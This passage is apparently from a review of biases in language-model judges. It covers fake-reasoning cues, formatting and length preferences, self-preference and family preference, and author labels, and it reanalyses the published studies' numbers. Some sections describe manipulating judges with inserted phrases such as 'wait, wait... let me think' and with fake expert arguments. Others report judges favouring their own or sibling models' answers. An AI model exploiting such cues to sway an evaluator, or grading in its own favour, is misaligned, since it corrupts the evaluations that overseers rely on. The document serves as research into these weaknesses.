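Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias, but their figures suggest the opposite. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four datasets, and the distilled Llama lost less than the original on three. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least of all, so other differences between models can matter more than reasoning.

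Individual cells in the table are unreliable. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on unaltered Emerton pairs should be about the same in every experiment, but it ranges from 54% to 70% across the study's four tests, so the difference between losing 45 points and 36 could easily be chance. The agreement across all four datasets is better evidence than any single cell.

The reasoning models also did better in the tests of position and distraction. On Emerton, DeepSeek-V3 chose the correct answer 93% of the time when it came second and only 39% of the time when it came first. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 85% and 60%. The distraction test added an irrelevant remark to the correct answer, such as a note that it "will go hiking this weekend". Accuracy on Emerton fell from 70% to 40% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 68% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1. It fell by 20 points for the original Llama and by 4 for the distilled one.

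Appeals to authority gave mixed results. When a false expert statement supported a wrong answer to a factual question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 11 points on average and DeepSeek-V3's by 22. In the Llama family, the reasoning model lost more than the original, about 20 points compared with 14. On the preference datasets, the expert statement sometimes raised accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 68% to 81% on Emerton, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the statement may have prompted the judge to check more carefully.

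These comparisons do not isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained differently after their shared base model, and the distilled Llama learned from another model's outputs. As in the probe by Zhu and colleagues, the results are about general reasoning models used as judges.

Wang and colleagues also found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers made DeepSeek's models choose the later one more often. The researchers suggest that models may treat whatever follows such a phrase as the conclusion because they are used to conclusions coming after reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar effect, so it is not limited to models that reason at length.

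### Text that only looks like reasoning

Several of the same researchers then built THEATER, a benchmark that tests for this effect with two kinds of manipulation. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ten reasoning models with seven ordinary ones on 100 pairs from each of eight datasets.

- Simple cues are phrases such as "let me think" between the two answers. The wrong answer always comes second, so a cue that pushes judges towards the later answer lowers their accuracy.
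- Fake arguments follow both answers and support the wrong one. Some only claim that most experts agree, while others imitate several steps of analysis or a change of mind.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are generally more robust. The abstract of the conference version, *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, describes a trade-off in which reasoning models are less robust on subjective tasks and more robust on factual ones. The detailed results only partly support this. For simple cues, the averages over the four preference datasets and the four factual datasets are as follows.

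| | Preference, ordinary models | Preference, reasoning models | Factual, ordinary models | Factual, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy, in points | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Verdicts that stayed the same | 80.3% | 74.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Reasoning models changed their verdicts more often but lost less accuracy. Both can be true because some changes turn a wrong verdict into a right one. Let $u$ be the share of verdicts that went from right to wrong, and $v$ the share that went from wrong to right. Then $u+v$ is the share that changed, and $u-v$ is the loss of accuracy. For the ordinary models on preference data,

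$$u = \frac{19.8 + 7.3}{2} \approx 13.5\%, \qquad v = \frac{19.8 - 7.3}{2} \approx 6.2\%.$$

For the reasoning models, $u$ is about 15.2% and $v$ about 10.1%, so most of their extra changes were corrections. Ordinary randomness explains this better than a stronger pull from the cue towards the wrong answer, which would have raised $u$ but not $v$. A judge that samples a long rationale has more chances to reach a different verdict. Measuring how often verdicts change when the judge sees the same prompt again would settle the question, but THEATER does not do this.

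The results for fake arguments fit the claimed trade-off better, at least when averaged by group. On Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset about truthful answers, accuracy with a fake argument averaged 55% for ordinary models and 52% for reasoning models. On chemistry questions, it averaged 41% for ordinary models and 57% for reasoning models. But the groups contain models of very different sizes, and the pattern does not hold when each reasoning model is compared with an ordinary model from the same developer.

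| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Truthy-DPO | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 51% / 55% | 33% / 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 53% / 60% | 33% / 32% |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 66% / 48% | 67% / 52% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest / GPT-5 | 60% / 70% | 65% / 62% |

On the subjective task, the reasoning model did better in three of the four pairs. On the factual task, only DeepSeek-R1 beat its pair, DeepSeek-V3, and it was also much better at unaltered chemistry questions in the earlier study. The table shows accuracy after the manipulation, so those scores reflect both general ability and resistance to fake arguments.

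The data are also inconsistent. On Truthy-DPO with simple cues, reasoning models average 57% accuracy in the summary by dataset but 68% in the model-by-model results. A difference of a few points between reasoning and non-reasoning models is too small to support a general claim about reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When given a fake argument, the models sometimes repeated parts of it in their own analysis, including the claim that many experts preferred one answer. Misleading text could plausibly enter a rationale this way. The published example for the "wait" cue is less convincing because DeepSeek-R1 reaches the correct conclusion with or without the cue, although its reasoning contains less doubt with it.

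A prompt that told judges to check their reasoning raised the reasoning models' accuracy on chemistry under simple cues by 4 to 10 points. On Truthy-DPO it appeared to do harm, with accuracy falling by up to 8 points. The largest fall was due to one model, o1-mini, whose accuracy dropped from 99% to 20% while the average of the other nine stayed at about 65%. The prompt therefore gave most reasoning models no clear benefit on this task, but the results don't show that checking their reasoning generally makes them worse.

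### Formatting when the content stays the same

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) tested how judges choose between plain and formatted versions of the same answer, which none of these experiments did. Five judges compared 50 answers in plain prose with versions in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Another 50 pairs each contained a short answer and a version nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts.

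The score is the share of verdicts that favor the formatted or longer version minus the share that favor the other. It runs from −1 to +1, and an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
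| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

To check whether the formatting made the answers better, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown answer 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but even if the true human rate were 70%, both Gemini models and Claude would be well above it.

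Position bias was no higher than 0.04, but the test was easy because the judges compared two identical answers and could call a tie. Order still mattered on MT-Bench, a set of real comparisons with human labels. When Soumik counted any disagreement between the two orders as a tie, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 3% to 14%. A judge can be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall if its changes in the two directions cancel out.

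The study compares prompts, not reasoning models with ordinary ones. The basic prompt called for a verdict with reasons, and a stronger one required a step-by-step analysis first. The stronger prompt reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also raised the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, although with 50 pairs only GPT-4o's increase is large enough to note. This increase may occur because a judge that lists the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one.

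Soumik also combined step-by-step analysis with a five-part rubric and ran this prompt with the answers in both orders. Claude's agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest in the study. But Claude did not become less biased about formatting or length. Its preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones.

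Step-by-step analysis alone helped most on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one. Claude's accuracy there rose from 74% to 87%. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025 on models that developers have since replaced.

### Why checkable and subjective tasks can give opposite answers

In Soumik's results by topic, judges showed more style bias on technical subjects than on matters of taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both scored +1.00 for markdown on maths questions, but only +0.25 and 0.00 respectively on creative writing. Part of this preference may be justified, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. But the two maths answers had the same content, so checking the maths gave the judge no reason to prefer either one. Being able to check the answers therefore doesn't protect a judge from style bias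 when both are correct.

The same bias can look harmless in one test and serious in another. Suppose bold headings triple a judge's odds of choosing an answer, whether or not the judge reasons. In each case, the headings are on the other answer.

| Comparison | Chance of choosing the plain answer, no headings | Chance with headings on the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer correct, judge decides quickly | 60% | 33% |
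| Plain answer correct, judge works out the solution | 99% | 97% |
| Both answers equally good, with or without reasoning | 50% | 25% |

In the maths comparison, reasoning reduces the effect of the headings from 27 points to 2, but the underlying bias hasn't changed, as the headings still have their full effect when the answers are equally good. This could explain why the Qwen3 judge improved so much on padded wrong answers, while step-by-step prompts did not reduce the preference for length in Soumik's judges.

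Some cues also become relevant when the task is subjective. A claim that most people prefer answer A is irrelevant to whether A's arithmetic is correct, but it is evidence about which answer people will like. In the study by Wang, Lou and colleagues, false majority claims lowered judges' accuracy by between 17 and 38 points on average across the preference datasets and by no more than 4 on the factual ones.

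Written criteria can give a judge a standard that reasoning alone cannot. On RewardBench's safety questions, where the right verdict depends on a policy about what to refuse, the Qwen3 judge scored 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning. But a rubric that rewards completeness may still lead the judge to favour the longer answer.

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the hardest comparisons become more common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a task 90% of the time, both answers will be correct in about 81% of random pairs. When both answers are correct, length and layout have more influence on the verdict.

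## Whether judges favour their own and related models

A model that drafts the boiler email and then chooses between its own draft and a rival's may pick its own more often than the draft deserves, even with no names attached. A model's own text still differs from other text in ways that could affect the verdict.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

One explanation is that the judge recognises its own answer and rates it higher for that reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on two summarisation tasks. The researchers used fine-tuning to vary how well a model recognised its own summaries, and the better it recognised them, the more it favoured them. But according to an Alignment Forum post with the same title, Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5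 or GPT-4, so recognition is unlikely to explain any preference it had for its own summaries over theirs.

The judge could also favour wording that is familiar to it. A language model writes text that it finds probable, so its own answers usually look more probable to it than another model's answers do. Perplexity measures this:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the judge assigns to token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. If the judge gives every token of one draft a probability of 0.5 and every token of another 0.25, the drafts' perplexities are 2 and 4. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to rate low-perplexity answers higher than people did. A judge with this tendency would favour its own text even without recognising it.

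Shared training data could have a similar effect across models. If two models were trained on the same examples, or one was trained on the other's outputs, they may have learned the same standard for a good answer.

Finally, a model can repeat its own mistakes when it judges. If it miscalculates 17 × 24 as 418 when answering, it may make the same error when judging and accept 418 as correct, whoever wrote it.

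These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Showing the authors' names strengthens the preference if the judge was unsure which answer was its own |
| Familiar wording | Rewriting both answers in a new style weakens the preference |
| Shared training data | The judge also favours related models |
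| Shared errors | The judge accepts the same mistake from any author |

### Comparing self-judgments with gold judgments

To remove the part of a judge's self-preference that better answers justify, Chen, Wang and colleagues calculate a DBG score, the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that gold judges give them:

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{own}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

The gold judgments combine the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 prompts, they gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, but individual gold and human verdicts matched only 74% of the time.

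Subtracting the gold win rate can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Without the subtraction, the 52.3% would look like a slight self-preference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. On prompts from AlpacaEval, DBG was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But as with Mismatch Degree, guessing can produce a high DBG. If a small model's answers are better in 8% of comparisons and it chooses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time. Its DBG is then 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

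The experiment on reasoning used three judges built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Judge | Gold win rate | Win rate it gave itself | DBG, in points | Difference in log-odds |
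|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.19 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 | 0.09 |

QwQ-32B has by far the lowest DBG, but its answers were so good that it could have overrated them by at most 7.6 points. The last column, calculated from the two win rates, reduces this problem by approximating the bias term $b$ in the Bradley-Terry model. On this scale, QwQ-32B shows about the same bias as the ordinary model.

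The differences are also small for a test with 500 prompts. If a judge disagrees with the gold verdict on a fifth of them, the 95% margin on its DBG is about ±4 points. The results give no sign that training a model to reason removes self-preference, but they don't show that it makes self-preference worse either. The judges were told to answer with only the letter A or B, so the experiment compares differently trained models and does not test the effect of writing a rationale.

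Chen, Wang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. Making the answers more "attractive" lowered DBG for two Llama models without post-training, from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A humorous style lowered it from 2.0 to 1.2 and from 8.4 to 5.9 for two instruction-tuned Qwen models.

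These results fit the familiar-wording explanation, but the rewriting may also have improved the weaker model's answers. That would move its gold win rate closer to 50% and lower its DBG even if the judge were guessing. The researchers checked that rewriting barely moved the answers on a map of their meaning, but this check is too coarse to rule out small improvements.

Shared training data reduced the gap too. After Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, the models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points respectively. The paper reports two different sets of earlier scores under the same model names, 10.5 and 2.1 in one and 6.1 and 7.6 in the other, but both models improved on either set. The lower scores do not make them fairer judges in general, because two models that write alike are less likely to prefer their own answers to each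 other's but might both favour their shared style over a third model's.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues used a program instead of gold judges to check the answers to 500 maths problems, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and coding tasks. They had each of eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare its own answers with those of the same seven other models, showing each pair of answers in both orders.

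Models that solved more of the tasks favoured their own answers more, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and most of this preference was justified. In maths comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time, and the large Llama model was right 95.2% of the time when it chose its own.

When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on knowledge questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, which was more common in stronger models in both subjects.

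When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time, yet it also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was the wrong one. Both figures can hold because it made few errors. If it nearly always chose its own answer when that answer was correct, the figures imply that its answer was the wrong one in only about 4% of these maths comparisons, so the bias would rarely show.

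Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they wrote more reasoning before the verdict. This is the best evidence that reasoning reduces a form of self-preference, but the long-reasoning judges were models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so part of the comparison changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning. The tasks were also ones in which reasoning can uncover the error. A judge that recalculates 17 × 24 as 408 will reject its own earlier answer of 418, but it would reject 418 from any other model too, so the improvement may partly reflect better error detection.

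### Substituting another model's wrong answer

To separate a preference for the judge's own text from a general failure to spot errors, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, its mistake had nothing to do with having written the answer. Let $s(a)$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to the better rival answer. Self-preference is then the average difference

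$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{substitute losing answer})\big].$$

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of both Chen groups, with 16 models in total. On average, judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original designs measured. With the control, judges in 44% of the experiments either showed no self-preference or favoured the substitute.

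Their results for the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts change the apparent effect of size. The middle column below is the first column minus the last.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Probability of choosing a substitute | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
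| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model chose the losing answer about half the time, no better than chance, whoever wrote it. The 32-billion-parameter model made far fewer mistakes but was about twice as likely to make one in its own favour as in another's. Larger Qwen judges are therefore more accurate, but the part of their error that depends on authorship is bigger.

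However, the substitutes match only on the outcome. A losing answer by the 32-billion-parameter model may have lost narrowly while its substitute lost badly, so even a fair judge could treat them differently. In maths, the substitute may also contain a different error. A judge that calculates the product as 418 would have no grounds to accept another model's 398, so the control does not fully remove the effect of shared errors.

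Roytburg and colleagues also asked ordinary instruction-tuned judges to reason step by step, and found limited evidence that this reduced self-preference once they applied the control. Because the judges' weights stay the same, this test isolates the effect of reasoning at inference time. Together with the uncontrolled results of Chen, Wei and colleagues, this finding suggests that reasoning mainly helps a judge find mistakes, including its own.

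### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues looked for self-preference where neither answer was clearly better. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts and used GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then judges its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The measure has two parts:

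- $\rho$, the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times;
- $\rho^{\text{null}}$, the share of equal pairs by other models in which it picks a designated target answer both times.

The bias is $\beta = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$. The baseline $\rho^{\text{null}}$ is needed because a judge that often changes its verdict when the answers swap places will rarely choose any answer twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its $\beta$ is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. It chose its own answer both times in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, so its $\beta$ is −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had scores close to zero.

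The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the limit for calling two answers equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the label of "equal" or "unequal" 79.8% of the time. Some "equal" pairs will therefore contain a better answer, and a judge may have chosen it because it was better.

Yang and colleagues say that the baseline also removes general preferences for length or style, but it can't remove them fully. Suppose a judge prefers bold headings and uses them in its own emails. It will choose its own email over a plain one of equal quality. Among other models' emails, the target has headings no more often than the alternative, so this preference doesn't change the baseline. The preference for headings therefore appears in $\beta$ as self-preference.

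To check whether better judges are fairer, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen models identified the better answer at least 80% of the time, but most of them were not neutral about their own answers. Six had a $\beta$ above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and three were in between.

Some apparently neutral models were poor judges. Llama-3.2-3B had a $\beta$ of −0.001, but it consistently chose its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs and the target in another 0.7%. A judge that always picked the first answer would score zero on both.

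The study provides little evidence about the effect of training a model to reason. Qwen3-235B had a $\beta$ of 0.124 in its reasoning version and 0.090 in its ordinary one. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.022, so the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were close to guessing even on the easy pairs, perhaps because the prompt required a one-letter verdict.

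Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning may reinforce self-preference, because the Qwen reasoning model scored 0.34 to 0.54 on the three main task types. Those tasks make up 86% of the prompts, so these scores are hard to reconcile with the model's overall score of 0.124.

The proposed remedy has the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can affect a general impression more easily than five separate comparisons. For example, a judge comparing two emails about a boiler repair might favour the tone of its own, but it would still have to identify which one asks for a repair date.

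Across four models with high bias, this reduced $\beta$ by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose $\beta$ fell by 69.9%; the other three averaged less than 20%. The paper describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately, but the baseline values match those from the one-letter comparisons. The reduction may therefore come from the five criteria or from letting the judge write more than one letter.

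Asking the same four models to explain their reasoning step by step before the verdict sometimes raised $\beta$ slightly, which makes the second possibility less likely. The result does not support the idea that reasoning alone reduces self-preference on open-ended tasks. Like the test by Roytburg and colleagues, this one changed only the prompt. None of the four models was a reasoning model, so the result may not apply to judges trained to reason.

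### Eight judges on medical questions

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked while treating patients. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without names, and was told not to guess which model had written them.

Their measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Let $r_{kj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best. For each question,

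$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. A strong answer does not by itself increase this bias, because all judges see the same text.

The average was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The ranks below follow from the published biases and win rates.

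| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answer | Average rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

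Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so its bias score could hardly have exceeded +1. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers almost at the top, while the other judges placed them in the middle.

Raw scores can hide a judge's bias towards its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less out of 5 than the other judges did, but it marked other models' answers down even more, so it still ranked its own above 93.7% of theirs.

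Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 of the questions with every author's name visible. On these questions, the bias averaged +1.240 when names were hidden. Showing the names lowered it by 0.094, or about 8% (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). Claude Opus 5 was the only judge whose individual change remained significant after correction for eight tests.

Because the answers and judges stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of true names fairly well. The result counts against recognition as the main cause of the preference, because showing the names should otherwise have strengthened it in any judge that had been unsure who wrote the answers. The judges might have avoided obvious favouritism once they saw the names, but in that case hiding the names would still not make them fair. Experiments with false or swapped labels can separate the effect of the name from the effect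 of the text.

The grading criteria did not cause the bias either, since it still averaged +1.26 on 100 questions without any criteria. Nor does a shared preference for long answers explain it. Longer answers generally ranked higher, gaining 1.31 places when length doubled, but judges showed less self-preference when their own answers were longer than usual.

In a second test, the models conducted 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen3.5-122B's rank fell from first to eighth as the judges saw more of the conversation, but at every length it ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did.

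The other judges' judgements are only a proxy for the quality of the answers. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases a judge may have been right to rank its own answer higher. The study shows that self-preference persists in capable models from 2026, but it can't show whether reasoning increased or reduced that preference, because it did not vary how much the judges reasoned.

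### Related models and preference leakage

If a model was trained on data written by its judge, the judge can overvalue habits the model learned from that data. Researchers call this preference leakage, and also use the term when the two are closely related in other ways, such as belonging to the same model family. Chen, Wang and colleagues guarded against it by choosing gold judges from different families than the models they tested.

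The medical study offers indirect evidence of family preference. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each answer's own author, so it does not show that sibling models favour each other. But the two published averages together suggest that they do. Let $a$ be the advantage that an answer gets from its author and $s$ the advantage from the author's sibling, both relative to judges from other families. If the family figure gives the two judges equal weight, then

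$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22.$$

The second equation contains $s/7$ because the sibling is one of the seven other judges in Answer Rank Bias. Solving the equations gives $a \approx 1.4$ and $s \approx 1.2$. If siblings had been neutral, the family figure would have been about 0.6. Most of what looks like self-preference in this study may therefore be a preference for the family's shared way of answering, which shared training explains better than self-recognition does. An effect this large also makes it more plausible that DeepSeek-R1's closeness to DeepSeek-V3 influenced its verdicts in the probe by Zhu and colleagues.

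Judges of image captions show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each caption writer's average score, they found that all 12 judges favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, which were trained partly on its training data or that of later LLaVA models. This is close to preference leakage, though the successors also share other features with LLaVA-1.5. The study does not test the effect of reasoning.

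Self-preference varies widely in older models too. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating it received from other judges. The differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash on one benchmark, and from −21% to +56% on their own set of prompts. This study also compared different models and did not test the effect of reasoning.

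Their method, UDA, adjusts each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges, and on their own prompts it narrowed the range to between −15% and +4%. Koyama and colleagues combined several caption judges into one score, which reduced self-preference without lowering agreement with human ratings overall. Both methods work best when the judges' biases differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges would remain in the consensus. If the preference for sibling models is nearly as strong as the medical results suggest, a panel needs judges from several families, because a second model from the same family would mostly repeat the first one's preferences.

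## Author labels, and whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

Experiments that change only the stated author of a text can also test whether a judge's rationale explains its verdict. Suppose a judge gives a draft of the boiler email a lower score when told that another model wrote it. A developer who reads the rationale can discover this bias if the label appears there, but not if the rationale covers only the draft's tone and structure.

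### Why a model's name is an unclear label

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title without author names, with the true names, and with false names.

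Without author names, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time and Gemini chose its own 45.3%. With true names, Claude's figure rose to 60% and Gemini's fell to 11.3%. These results alone would suggest that Claude favours its own posts when the names are shown, and that Gemini disfavours its own.

The apparent self-preference was at least partly a response to each name's reputation, since Claude's name generally helped a post and Gemini's name hurt it. When Saraf and colleagues put Claude's name on Gemini's posts, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. When they put Gemini's name on Claude's posts, Claude chose them only 18.5% of the time. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only 30 posts and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests.

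### "Your own" and "another language model"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) left out model names to avoid the effects of reputation. Its labels described the work only as the judge's "own selection" or as that of "another language model".

They also removed each model's writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements, such as an event or a character, from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

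Without labels, the judges showed little self-preference. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality, Chae and colleagues estimated an advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own selections. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. They take this as evidence against the idea that judges favour familiar material. But the wording came from the shared pool, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge favours wording it would have used.

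For the label experiment, the researchers formed 40 pairs for each judge, using some selections more than once. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally. The judge then scored every selection individually under two labels, "own" and "another language model." Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the elements depended on one another. Who had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points.

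All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. A label can sometimes be evidence of quality, but ten models cannot all be better than the average of the other nine, so at least some of the judges were wrong to treat the "own" label as evidence of higher quality.

Labelling work as the judge's own raised scores by an average of 0.15 points compared with no label, and labelling it as another model's lowered them by 0.28. Six judges showed both effects, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. How the overall gap divides between the two labels is less certain than the gap itself, because the labelled prompts also explained that the elements had been chosen as the most useful for a story.

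The effect also appeared when the same judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the score for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. The label can therefore change a judge's scores for specific qualities as well as its overall score.

Chae and colleagues used high reasoning effort for every model that supported it, so reasoning at length does not prevent the effect. They did not repeat the test with reasoning off, so reasoning could still have reduced the effect. The earlier Qwen3 comparison did switch reasoning on and off, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the influence of author names in conversation.

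In the medical study, by contrast, true names slightly weakened self-preference. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" has a reputation, and the judge may not recognise it as its own, whereas the phrase "your own selection" makes clear that the selection is the judge's.

### How often rationales mention the cue

Chae and colleagues analysed only the scores, but Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, also examined the judges' explanations. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a statement about the source or date of each text, then had the models judge the pair again with the statements swapped.

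The cue acknowledgment rate (CAR) measures how often the judge gives the cue as a reason:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\text{explanations that mention the cue as a reason}}{\text{all explanations}}$$

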